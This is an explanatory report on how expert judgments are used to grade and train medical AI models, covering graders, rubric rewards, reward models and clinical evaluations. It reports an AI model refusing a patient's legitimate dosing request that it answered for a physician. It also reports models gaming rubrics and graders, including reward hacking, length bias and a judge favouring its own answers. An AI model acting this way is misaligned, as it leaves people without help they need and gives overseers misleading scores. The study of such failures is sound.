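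Suppose physicians compare models A and B on 400 questions and prefer A on 52 percent of them. The grader picks A on 61 percent of the same questions, 9 points more than the physicians. On another 10,000 questions, the grader picks A 60 percent of the time. With λ = 1, the estimate is 60 + (52 − 61) = 51 percent.

The best weight is usually smaller. It is

λ = covariance of expert and grader verdicts / ((1 + L/U) × variance of the grader's verdicts),

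where L is the number of pairs the experts judged and U the number only the grader judged. Suppose the physicians and the grader both choose A on 196 of the 400 questions and both choose B on 144. On another 48 only the grader chooses A, and on the remaining 12 only the physicians do. The covariance is then 0.173 and the grader's variance 0.238, so λ is about 0.70, and the estimate is

0.70 × 60 + (52 − 0.70 × 61) = 51.3 percent.

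The margin falls from 4.9 percentage points with the physicians alone to 3.5 with the grader added. To get a 3.5-point margin without the grader, the developer would need about 775 expert judgments instead of 400.

Gao and colleagues show that when the grader judges far more pairs than the experts do, the share of expert judgments saved is about the square of the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. In the example the correlation is 0.71, so about half are saved. The formula removes the grader's bias. Even a grader that tended to disagree with the experts would help, because λ would be negative.

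Because the saving is the square of the correlation, a mediocre grader is much less useful than you might expect from its agreement rate. If each side prefers A about half the time and there are no ties, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus 1. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34 percent of about 55,000 human votes from a public arena, which gives a correlation of about 0.37 and a saving of only 13 percent. A grader would need about 85 percent agreement to save half. The arena votes came from the crowd, and the figure for experts could well be lower, since the graders Jha tested agreed less with experts than with crowdworkers.

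The method saves money if

expert judgments saved × price of each > grader judgments × price of each + setup costs.

In the example, the developer saves 375 expert judgments, worth about $3,300 at $8.75 each, and runs the grader on 10,400 pairs. Ignoring setup costs, this saves money if generating and grading each pair of answers costs less than about 32 cents. With GPT-5.2's agreement rate, the limit would be about 5 cents. If each expert judgment took an hour, the limit in the original example would be over $7. The method is therefore most useful for slow, expensive judgments, if an automated grader can predict them reasonably well.

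The correction also requires the experts to judge a random sample of the same kind of questions. If a developer sends them only the hardest cases, the grader's errors on those cases will be a poor guide to its errors elsewhere. Arenas may use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next, but most versions of the method assume that they don't. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings built this way.

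## Turning expert judgments into automated graders and training rewards

Prediction-powered inference can correct a grader's average verdict, but training needs a score for every answer, and the correction doesn't show which scores are wrong. Training also produces more answers than experts could read. One pass through 20,000 questions with 16 answers to each produces 320,000 answers. Having physicians judge them all at $8.75 per judgment would cost $2.8 million. Developers therefore ask experts for a small number of criteria or labels and leave the rest to an automated grader.

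### From a criterion to a reward

The process usually has four steps:

1. Experts write criteria for good answers, or label example answers.
2. The developer gives the criteria to a language model, or trains a model on the labels, and compares its verdicts with experts' verdicts on other answers.
3. If the two agree well enough, the grader scores answers that no expert reads.
4. The scores become the rewards in reinforcement learning.

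For the methotrexate question, a pharmacist might write the criterion "says to take the drug once a week". She writes it once, and the grader applies it to thousands of answers. The grader has to accept "every Monday" and reject "once a week, or daily if the pain is bad". If it accepts the second, training will teach the model to give that answer.

### What agreement with physicians means on HealthBench

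HealthBench's grader is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' on 3,000 examples and found a macro-F1 of 0.707. Physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

F1 measures how far two raters agree on one label:

F1 = 2 × cases where both chose the label / (times the first chose it + times the second chose it).

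Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. A score of 0.68 is about what two physicians in Borgohain and Mariathas's data would get if one were graded against the other. The physicians said yes 77 percent of the time and disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. In 1,000 cases, two of them would both say yes about 658 times and both say no about 117 times. That gives an F1 of 0.85 for yes and 0.51 for no, which average to 0.68. Two people who guessed at random, each saying yes 77 percent of the time, would score 0.50.

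The low F1 for "no" matters most here. It means that when one physician says a reply fails a criterion, the other agrees only about half the time.

Matching physicians who disagree this much is a weak standard for a grader. If every criterion has a right verdict and each physician independently gets it wrong 13 percent of the time, two physicians will disagree in about 23 percent of cases, roughly as they did on HealthBench. A grader with the same error rate would agree with the physicians as often as they agree with each other, and a developer could report that it performs at the level of a physician.

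But the grader's mistakes do more damage in training. Different physicians tend to make mistakes on different answers, so their mistakes partly cancel out. A grader tends to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of answer, and a model that learns to write that kind of answer gets rewarded every time. An overall macro-F1 is also a weak measure of how well a grader handles rare criteria. A grader could miss every dangerous dose and still score well if few answers contain one.

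A grader can be good enough for estimating averages but not for training. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check Google's AI search summaries against HealthBench's rubrics. Where the physicians had anticipated a particular inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2 percent of the summaries made one. The true figure could be several points higher or lower, but the problem would be serious either way.

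### Graders for clinical reasoning

The physicians in HealthBench's check gave yes-or-no verdicts. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, tested graders on more complicated scoring. Their dataset, GRAND-ROUNDS, contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave in seven published studies. Clinicians had written some of the answers and AI models the others. Buckley and colleagues gave eight language models the studies' rubrics and measured how often each model's score agreed with the physicians':

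| Task | Agreement between physicians | Best model's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult diagnoses from a medical journal | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| NEJM Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Real emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases, scored out of 19 | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Decisions about treatment | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

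No model matched the physicians on all five tasks. The table also makes the models look better than they are, because it reports the best one for each task, chosen after the results were known. Claude was best on three tasks but agreed with physicians on only 28 percent of the landmark cases. A developer wouldn't know which model to use without collecting physicians' scores first.

A fixed correction for harshness wouldn't help either, because Claude graded the journal cases more harshly than the physicians did (an average of 71 percent to their 88) but the emergency cases more leniently (82 percent to 78).

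A little training on physicians' scores helped much more. Buckley and colleagues took Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough to run inside a hospital, and trained it on 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points on all five tasks, and on three it matched or exceeded physicians' agreement with each other. On the landmark cases, agreement rose from 46 to 61 percent after training on 93 scored answers to two cases. Putting scored examples in the prompt instead gave mixed results, and on the NEJM Healer cases it lowered agreement from 76 to 67 percent.

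The trained grader, PrecepTron, imitates a few particular physicians, so it also learns their habits. Buckley and colleagues suspect that one of its scores was generous because the grading it learned from was lenient. On the emergency cases, its kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60 even though its raw agreement rose.

Another clinical grader had better reported results. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), physicians broke each expected answer into small criteria and linked every medical claim to a passage in a source. The grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.930 against the majority vote of three physicians. Individual physicians averaged 0.904 against labels from two colleagues, with a fourth physician settling disagreements. Both sets of labels amount to a majority of three, so the comparison is fairly even, although the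 two sets are not identical.

Most of the improvement over HealthBench probably comes from the criteria. The physicians also agreed far more here than on HealthBench, which suggests the verdicts were easier to give. The check also covered only one model's answers to 159 questions in Chinese. And the grader did worse than the average physician on one of the six kinds of criteria, detecting critical errors (0.906 versus 0.930). That difference could be chance, but mistakes on this kind of criterion do the most harm.

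### What a grader misses when an answer leaves something out

Missing advice is harder for a grader to spot than a dangerous statement, because it isn't in the text. In *IatroBench*, Gringras studied such omissions using 60 medical scenarios in which the usual referral would not help. In one, a patient has ten days of alprazolam left, her psychiatrist has retired, and stopping suddenly could cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give her a plan for reducing the dose, but gave a detailed one when the question seemed to come from a psychiatrist.

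Gringras scored omissions from 0 (none) to 4 (a complete refusal). Among answers that a more detailed evaluation had scored 1 or higher, a standard grader, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 73 percent as 0. Agreement between the two was hardly better than chance (kappa = 0.045).

Claude Opus 4.6 gave the detailed scores, although the abstract attributes them to a physician. Claude followed a procedure that Gringras, a physician, had designed. Two physicians checked 100 answers, and Claude agreed with Gringras about as well as the second physician did (weighted kappas of 0.571 and 0.578). In a pilot, the kappa had been only 0.13, and it rose after Gringras standardised how the physicians scored.

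The 73 percent also includes mild cases, scored 1, in which the answer contains the right information but buries it in warnings. Gringras chose the scenarios to provoke excessive caution, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary medical questions. The study does show that two graders can differ greatly on omissions. Even with the same instructions, Claude scored omissions half a point higher than Gemini on average.

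If a grader gives both the refusal and the dosing plan a 0, training with it may give the model no reason to prefer the plan. If the grader also penalises risky statements, refusing becomes the safer way to earn a reward. Gringras thinks this helps explain why the models withheld advice, but he didn't train a model to test it.

### Specialist labels in HelpSteer3

Some developers skip written criteria and train a reward model directly on specialists' preferences. NVIDIA's open dataset for this purpose has 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how three to five people compared each pair of answers on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". Scale AI recruited the raters for general, scientific and coding questions, and the translation company Translated recruited those for other languages.

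The entry requirements differed by field, and Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on each group's labels. They tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which ask a reward model to pick the correct answer from a pair:

| Questions | Raters' extra requirement | Comparisons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics | Relevant degree | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
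| Code | Work as a software engineer | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Other languages | Fluency | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

The scientists' labels did about as well as the general ones with roughly a quarter as many comparisons. This may mean each specialist label was more useful for training the reward model. But the two sets of labels also covered different questions, and extra labels may have stopped helping after the first few thousand.

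The engineers' work experience gave the reward model trained on their labels no clear advantage in spotting correct code. It got 54.8 percent of JudgeBench's coding questions right, compared with 59.5 percent for the model trained on general labels, a difference of only two questions out of 42. On RM-Bench's coding section, the engineers' version was slightly ahead. Wang and colleagues point out that they had told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness.

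RM-Bench's other results show the effect of style more clearly. The engineers' reward model chose the correct answer 94.0 percent of the time when that answer was also longer or better formatted, but only 52.2 percent of the time when the wrong answer was. When experts are asked to reward style, a reward model trained on their judgments can learn to rely on it.

Wang and colleagues then used their reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The training algorithm generated several answers to each prompt and made an answer more likely if it scored higher than the others. Training with a reward model based on the general, scientific and coding labels together raised Llama's score from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a test that uses difficult prompts from the public arena.

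This large gain doesn't come from expertise alone, because nearly three fifths of those labels came from the general raters. An older reward model, trained on NVIDIA's previous dataset, already raised the score to 80.7. The multilingual reward model was the most accurate on RM-Bench but raised the score only to 69.8. Some of the gain may also reflect longer answers, because Arena Hard uses an automated grader and the reward model that produced the largest gain was more influenced by answer length than the multilingual one.

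### Clinicians' feedback at a Swiss hospital

CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, adapted Meditron, an open medical model with 70 billion parameters, with feedback from its own clinicians. It reports that 241 clinicians from 22 specialties wrote more than 3,700 cases and gave over 12,500 evaluations on MOOVE, the site that Elhassan and colleagues studied. The hospital used this feedback both to train the model and to assess it. It says the new version improved significantly on 11 qualities, including safety and clarity, and performed about as well as leading commercial models.

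The hospital's announcement gives neither the training method nor the size of any gain. *Keeping humans in the loop* (Carra, 2026), a presentation by a team member, gives somewhat lower totals (231 experts and 3,394 cases) and describes the study as under review. The team compared the trained model with the model before training, so even a large gain wouldn't show that clinicians' labels work better than other people's.

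Evidence from the same site, MOOVE, gives some reason for caution. Elhassan and colleagues found that in 19.8 percent of votes, the clinician's chosen answer was no better than the other on any safety-related criterion. Even if most of these were ties between safe answers, a reward model can learn from such votes only about other qualities. These may include length, since preferred answers tended to be longer.

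In a separate assessment, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine*, Klug, Burger and colleagues (2026) rated Meditron-3's clarity and fairness as acceptable for intensive care but found it lacking in relevance, completeness and agreement with guidelines. Several of these researchers work on the CHUV project. They don't specify in their summary whether they tested the version trained on clinicians' feedback.

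### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can also supply the reward without a reward model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this at Scale AI on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. A second model, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers. In one version of the method, the reward is

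reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a named mistake 0.9. In another version, the grader reads the rubric and gives one overall score from 1 to 10.

The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question. An algorithm called GRPO then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

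advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Gunjal and colleagues compared the resulting model with one trained the same way, except that its grader scored each answer from 1 to 10 without seeing a rubric. The best rubric method achieved relative gains over that model of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

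A language model wrote those rubrics, so the main experiment says little about human experts. A smaller one does. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's overall score | 23.9% |
| Grader's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
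| Rubric by a language model, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a language model, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a language model wrote from reference answers, even though physicians also wrote the rubrics for the test; Gunjal and colleagues call the results comparable. When the language model wrote rubrics without the reference answers, the score fell by 3.9 points, so good source material seems to have mattered more than who wrote the criteria. If this holds elsewhere, a developer could pay experts to write or check one good answer per question and have a model write the criteria. Scale AI sells expert labour, so this result doesn't obviously serve its interests.

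### Expert labels have not had a fair test against crowd labels

None of these training studies changes only the raters. HelpSteer3's groups judged different questions, CHUV compared its model with an earlier version, and Gunjal and colleagues compared physicians with a language model. Their gains show that training on specialist feedback or detailed rubrics can work, but not that it works better than training on crowd labels.

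MultiPref has expert and crowdworker verdicts on the same answers, so it would suit a fair comparison of the two as training data. A researcher could train one reward model on the experts' verdicts and another on the crowdworkers', with the same starting model and settings, then use each to train a chat model. Specialists who had not supplied any labels could compare the chat models' answers without knowing which model wrote which answer, and the researcher could test accuracy using questions with known answers. Repeating the training several times with different random seeds would show whether the gap was larger than the usual variation between runs.

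The result could go either way, because the two groups ranked the models in the same order but often differed on individual labels.

### Higher scores without better answers

A model can learn to meet a rubric's criteria without becoming more useful. Suppose the methotrexate rubric has these weights: 1 for saying to take the drug weekly, 0.7 each for listing side effects and mentioning blood tests, 0.3 for plain language, and 0.9 for not recommending a daily dose. The total is 3.6. The model writes four answers, all of which recommend a daily dose. Three list side effects in plain language and earn 1.0/3.6, or 0.28. The fourth does the same but also mentions blood tests, and earns 1.7/3.6, or 0.47.

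The fourth answer scored above the group's average of 0.33, so GRPO makes it more likely, even though its dose is wrong. The rubric penalised the error correctly, but the penalty had no effect because every answer in the group had the same error. Training will correct the dose only if the model sometimes writes the right one, and a larger group is more likely to include an answer that does.

Rubrics mostly reward answers for including content, which encourages models to add more of it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that about 90 percent of the criteria in their own rubrics rewarded including something, while about 9 percent required avoiding something. HealthBench's criteria were more balanced, at 76 and 23 percent. The problems they found with their rubrics also appeared on HealthBench but were smaller, which is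 consistent with one-sided rubrics being part of the cause. Three members of the team had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*.

A rubric may also reward lucky guesses. Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 only about the first 40 words of difficult diagnostic cases, which usually run to more than 1,000. It solved 42 percent of them when the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in a list of ten, but 12 percent when only its first choice counted. A model trained under the more lenient rule could earn rewards by listing common possibilities without reasoning about the patient.

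In a study of fertility treatment, experts preferred plans from a model that did not have the best automatic score. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* compared several training methods, and GRPO gave the most accurate entries in structured treatment plans. Two specialists, who didn't know where each plan came from, chose the plan from a model trained only on examples as the best in 51.2 percent of choices, GRPO's in 26.2 percent and the original doctor's in 22.6 percent. This result is suggestive at most because it comes from two reviewers at one centre, and the differences in their detailed ratings were not statistically significant.

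**Using the same rubric for training and testing** can hide all of these problems. Gunjal and colleagues kept their test questions separate, but GPT-4o mini graded both the training answers and the test answers. If GPT-4o mini scores confident phrasing too highly, the trained model will learn to write that way, and its test scores will rise even if its answers are no better. In the smaller experiment, physicians from the same project had also written the rubrics for both sets of questions. The gain on GPQA Diamond is better evidence because that test has an answer key, though answering multiple-choice science questions is very different from advising a patient.

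A developer can guard against this by testing with a different grader and with experts who had no part in the rubrics. The graders Jha tested agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts, so a second automated grader may have the same weakness as the first and isn't enough by itself.

Averaging labels can hide a disagreement before training starts. For each pair of answers, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most and discarded the others. They dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. Suppose two of five raters think answer 1 is better (−2 and −2) and three prefer answer 2 (+2, +2 and +3). The procedure keeps the last three ratings and records that answer 2 is better, but not that two raters disagreed.

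This removes careless ratings but also reasoned minority views. The dataset's very high agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.89, therefore describes only the ratings that remained. A reward model trained on these labels can't learn where specialists were divided, so it may reward a confident answer to a question that called for a careful one. Keeping the discarded ratings would let a developer give less weight to pairs on which specialists disagreed.

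### When physicians can no longer improve the answer

All these methods assume that experts can recognise a better answer than the model's own. OpenAI tested a related ability in its original HealthBench study by giving physicians its models' answers and asking them to write better ones. The physicians improved on the answers of the September 2024 models but not on those of the April 2025 models, where their answers scored 0.48 and the models' own scored 0.49.

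The physicians may still have improved the answers, because HealthBench's rubrics reward completeness and can give a shorter answer a lower score. Suppose physicians correct a dangerous error in one of 50 answers, which raises its score by 0.5, and shorten the other 49, which lowers each score by 0.02. The average falls by about 0.01, the same as the difference in OpenAI's study, although the answers have become safer. OpenAI would have to report corrections of serious errors separately to show whether anything like this happened.

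But the result does suggest that experts' answers are becoming less useful as examples for models to copy. Imitating experts' answers also gave the lowest score of the six methods in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment. Models have improved a lot since April 2025, so a physician's quick rewrite is even less likely to raise a score now.

Experts may still be able to judge answers they couldn't have written. A pharmacist can check a dose against a reference book much faster than she can write a complete guide to the drug. But the experts in *EduPanel* missed more than half of the planted errors. If a model's remaining mistakes are too subtle for a physician to notice in a minute, the physician's preference will depend mostly on qualities such as clarity and length, as a layperson's often does.

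Before paying for thousands of labels, developers can plant known errors in the newest model's answers and count how many the experts find, first unaided and then with more time, reference works or a second model that flags doubtful claims. For errors that the experts miss even with this help, developers need evidence from outside the panel, such as laboratory results or patient outcomes.

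## Whose expertise should count

A pharmacist knows better than a patient's son how often the patient should take methotrexate, but the pharmacist shouldn't necessarily settle everything else in an AI model's answer. A developer choosing raters has to answer two separate questions, who is likely to be right and who is entitled to decide.

Suppose the son reads in a model's answer that his mother should take 15 mg once a week and never daily, that a glass of wine on Sundays is fine, and that he must be very careful because a mistake with this drug could kill her. The weekly schedule is a fact. Alcohol and methotrexate can both damage the liver, so the advice about wine depends on a judgment about how much extra risk is worth taking. The warning is largely a matter of tone, and it may make one reader careful but frighten another into throwing the tablets away.

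### Choosing between experts without being one

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, when the novice doesn't know enough to judge their claims directly. A developer without medical training has this problem whenever two physicians give opposite verdicts on an answer. Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence:

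- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other's objections
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including formal credentials
- whether either expert has an interest or bias
- how often each has been right before

A novice who can't follow an argument can still notice when one expert leaves objections unanswered, but a practised debater can answer objections well without expertise in the subject. Credentials, such as the licences that MedArena checks, are evidence only of general competence.

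Counting experts can mislead if some of them simply follow others. Suppose one physician calls an answer safe and a second physician, who has seen that verdict, agrees. The second opinion multiplies the odds that the answer is safe by

P(second agrees | answer is safe) / P(second agrees | answer is unsafe).

If a second physician always copies the first, she agrees whether the first is right or wrong, so her agreement adds nothing. If she would agree with 90 percent of correct verdicts but only 60 percent of mistaken ones, her agreement multiplies the odds that the first physician is right by 1.5. Goldman didn't require experts to be fully independent, because a colleague who catches some of the first physician's mistakes is worth consulting.

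Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence of who is an expert. Novices can use them even if they couldn't judge the earlier answers when they were given, because time often makes a claim easy to check. Most people can't calculate the date of an eclipse, for example, but anyone can look up on the day. Errors planted in AI answers similarly let non-experts check how well a rater judges those answers.

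### Why knowing better doesn't settle who decides

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argued that being right more often doesn't give anyone the right to rule. He accepted that some political decisions are better than others and that some people may be better at recognising them, but he called it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that these people should be in charge. In his view, political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. An educated elite might also share biases that outweigh its knowledge, and people can reasonably suspect this without being able to prove it.

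Estlund was writing about laws, which people have to obey. Users can ignore a chatbot's advice or try another model, so his objection is weaker against letting physicians rank models than against letting them govern. The objection is stronger when a hospital gives its patients only one model, or when a developer trains a panel's values into the answers without telling anyone. But it doesn't support letting a crowd vote on a dose. Estlund defended democracy partly because he thought it made better decisions than chance, and the crowd does worse than chance on the methotrexate question.

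The pharmacist should therefore decide whether the weekly dose is right, because that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. She can estimate how much a weekly glass of wine adds to the risk, but the mother is entitled to decide whether to accept it. The model's answer makes that decision for the mother by calling the wine "fine". An expert rater could fairly mark the answer down for failing to explain the risk, but not for letting a patient take a small risk that the rater would avoid.

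Readers are the best judges of the warning's tone, except where tone affects safety. A gentler warning could lead more people to take the drug daily, for example. A developer could test this by asking readers how often they would take the drug after reading the warning.

### Specialists, local practitioners, patients and users

Specialists' judgment should count most when a mistake is serious and other people can't see it. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from real requests that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a slower infusion with extra medication. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and it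 got the better grade. Both plans sound careful, so a layperson would have little chance of telling which was dangerous. Her wish to continue should affect how hard her doctors look for a safe way to do so, but it doesn't make the infusion safer.

Practitioners with local knowledge can notice when correct advice is useless. A nurse at a rural clinic knows which drugs are in stock, which tests the laboratory can run and which diseases are common. She would also notice what the test questions leave out. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,707 consumer questions from six public health benchmarks, including HealthBench. Only 39 mentioned malaria and 25 mentioned tuberculosis. Eleven percent referred to children or to people over 65. The researchers all work at Apple, which has an interest in consumer health, but others can easily check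 the counts.

Local practice can also be wrong. A doctor who gives antibiotics for every cold may call it local knowledge, and a developer who defers to her will train the model to make the same mistake. Her experience is a better guide to what is possible where she works than to whether a treatment is effective.

Patients know what it is like to live with an illness and its treatment, and specialists may not ask them about it. When rheumatology researchers began inviting patients to their OMERACT conferences, which set standards for what trials should measure, the patients said that fatigue was one of their worst problems. Trials of rheumatoid arthritis treatments rarely measured it, and in 2007 OMERACT recommended that they should. A panel of rheumatologists scoring an AI model's answers about methotrexate could likewise overlook how tired many people feel the day after a dose.

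One patient's experience is still a poor guide to what will happen to another. Someone who took a drug without trouble may underrate a rare side effect. Patients are therefore better placed to say which outcomes matter than to estimate how likely they are.

Ordinary users have a simpler claim, because the answer is for them and they know whether they understood it and whether it dealt with their problem. A physician may prefer a technical explanation that the user would give up on. But users can miss an error that is stated confidently, as Rajkomar and colleagues point out. In the methotrexate example, the user is also the patient's son, not the patient. He may like a reassuring answer, but his mother takes the tablets, and liking the answer doesn't give him the right to accept a risk for her.

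### Guidelines instead of individual opinion

In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) object to HealthBench's reliance on individual physicians. Evidence-based medicine ranks expert opinion below good trials and systematic reviews. They argue that rewarding models for matching physicians' opinions may teach the models those physicians' regional habits and personal quirks. They expect the most harm in poorer countries, because the test has little coverage of common tropical diseases and its criteria may contradict local guidelines.

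Each criterion would cite the published clinical guideline it came from, including the version. Recommendations with better evidence would carry more weight, so a criterion might be worth 10 points if strong trials support it and 5 if the evidence is weak. Local conditions could override the general rule.

Scoring answers against clinical guidelines would make the scores much easier to check. If two physicians disagree about a dose, a developer could look up the guideline instead of averaging their votes. But experts write the guidelines too, and some of them have ties to drug companies. Guidelines also go out of date and often deal with one disease at a time, while many patients have several. They offer little help with much of what HealthBench measures, such as whether a model asked for missing information. Mutisya and colleagues are right about questions that a good, current guideline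 covers, but somebody still has to judge the rest.

Guidelines also differ between countries. Doctors in Germany often prescribe metamizole for pain, while the US took it off the market in the 1970s because in rare cases it causes a dangerous loss of white blood cells. A German and an American physician could agree on every fact about the drug and still disagree about an answer that recommends it. Averaging their scores would be pointless, because the right answer depends on where the patient lives. HealthBench's physicians came from 60 countries, but that variety doesn't help if the model has no information about which country's rules apply. The German regulator's authority in Germany also comes from German law, not from knowing more than the American regulator, which is the distinction Estlund had in mind.

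### Two clinical evaluations with opposite results

In 2026, two research groups asked US clinicians to judge answers to real clinical questions, and reached opposite conclusions about whether doctors should use general-purpose models or specialised tools. The main tool in dispute is OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature and answers with citations.

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, first used only public tests and an AI grader. A reviewer for *Nature Medicine* objected that OpenAI had made one of the tests, the grader and one of the top-scoring models, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. The team, mostly from the New York hospital system NYU Langone, then added 100 questions that clinicians had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT. Twelve US clinicians scored the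 answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.62, GPT-5.2 3.54 and Claude Opus 4.6 3.52. The clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI averaged 3.24 and 3.17. *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026.

All 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, although they agreed poorly on individual answers (an alpha of 0.10 to 0.20). This is possible because each clinician's ranking was based on an average over about 25 answers per system.

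The scores are weaker evidence of medical accuracy than the ranking suggests. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with 2.84. If its overall score is a plain average of the four qualities, it averaged 3.37 on correctness, completeness and safety. UpToDate refused to answer 19 percent of the questions. If each refusal got a 1 on everything, its other answers averaged 3.68, about as good as Gemini's. The clinicians didn't find significantly more harmful content or invented facts in any one system's answers, but 100 questions are too few to rule out a difference in rare errors. In *Medicine*, a report for the German site heise, Dennstädt adds that the raters often commented that OpenEvidence left out safety-relevant information.

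OpenEvidence (2026) announced in a July press release that physicians in an independent Stanford-Harvard study had chosen its tool more often than all other external AI chatbots combined. In that study, the revised version of *First, do NOHARM*, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans for six cases each and could use any resource they liked for two of them. They used OpenEvidence for 45 of these 202 responses (22.3 percent) and other outside chatbots for 40 (19.8 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. The study didn't ask physicians which answers were better, and habit may have influenced their choice of tool as much as quality did.

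The rest of the NOHARM study does favour clinical tools. Panels of three physicians rated how helpful or harmful 4,249 possible actions would be, and an automated grader compared each system's advice with these ratings. Depending on the system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, mostly because it left out something important. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates.

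The real counterpart to the NYU study is a separate one. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare pairs of unlabelled answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Each physician judged questions from his or her own specialty. For each system, the main result was

win difference = (wins − losses) / number of comparisons.

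On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, which probably lowered its score. But OpenEvidence scored +17.2 on accuracy even when its answer was the shorter one, so length doesn't explain its lead.

The physicians' ratings of sources are harder to trust. OpenEvidence had its largest lead on this measure (+38.8), even though the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without citations. They may have noticed guidelines named in the text, or rated sources highly in answers they liked for other reasons.

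| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues (NOHARM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose questions | Clinicians using NYU Langone's GPT | Doctors using OpenEvidence, plus 187 questions from HealthBench | Stanford primary care doctors writing to specialists |
| Whose judgment | 12 US clinicians | 149 US physicians in matching specialties | 29 physicians, through an automated grader |
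| Who did better | General models | OpenEvidence | Clinical tools |
| Money and interests | Public and foundation grants; the senior author consults for Google | OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians; no author works for it | Public, university and foundation grants; several authors consult for Google |

Each of the first two studies took its questions from people who had already chosen one kind of tool. Adam Rodman, a physician and co-author of the NOHARM study, says in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If other doctors do the same, each product may be better at the questions its own users ask.

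But the choice of questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because both teams also used HealthBench questions and still got different results. In the NYU study, a panel of three AI models gave GPT-5.2 88.0 points and OpenEvidence 62.6. Feng and colleagues' physicians preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy by 14.1 points. The NYU panel applied HealthBench's rubrics, while the physicians compared answers directly. The panel's three models were also among the systems being graded. When Feng and colleagues used AI judges, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, although the judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best. The products had also changed between the studies. The NYU team typed its questions into the clinical tools' websites, while Feng and colleagues queried every system through its programming interface.

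Having 149 raters is an advantage over having 12, but OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians to get them, and only 1.2 percent completed the survey. About half of the respondents already had an OpenEvidence account. When Feng and colleagues included the physicians who saw citations, OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 points among the others. Familiarity may therefore account for some of the lead, but probably not most of it. Physicians who answer a company's email may also think well of the company, even if they have no account.

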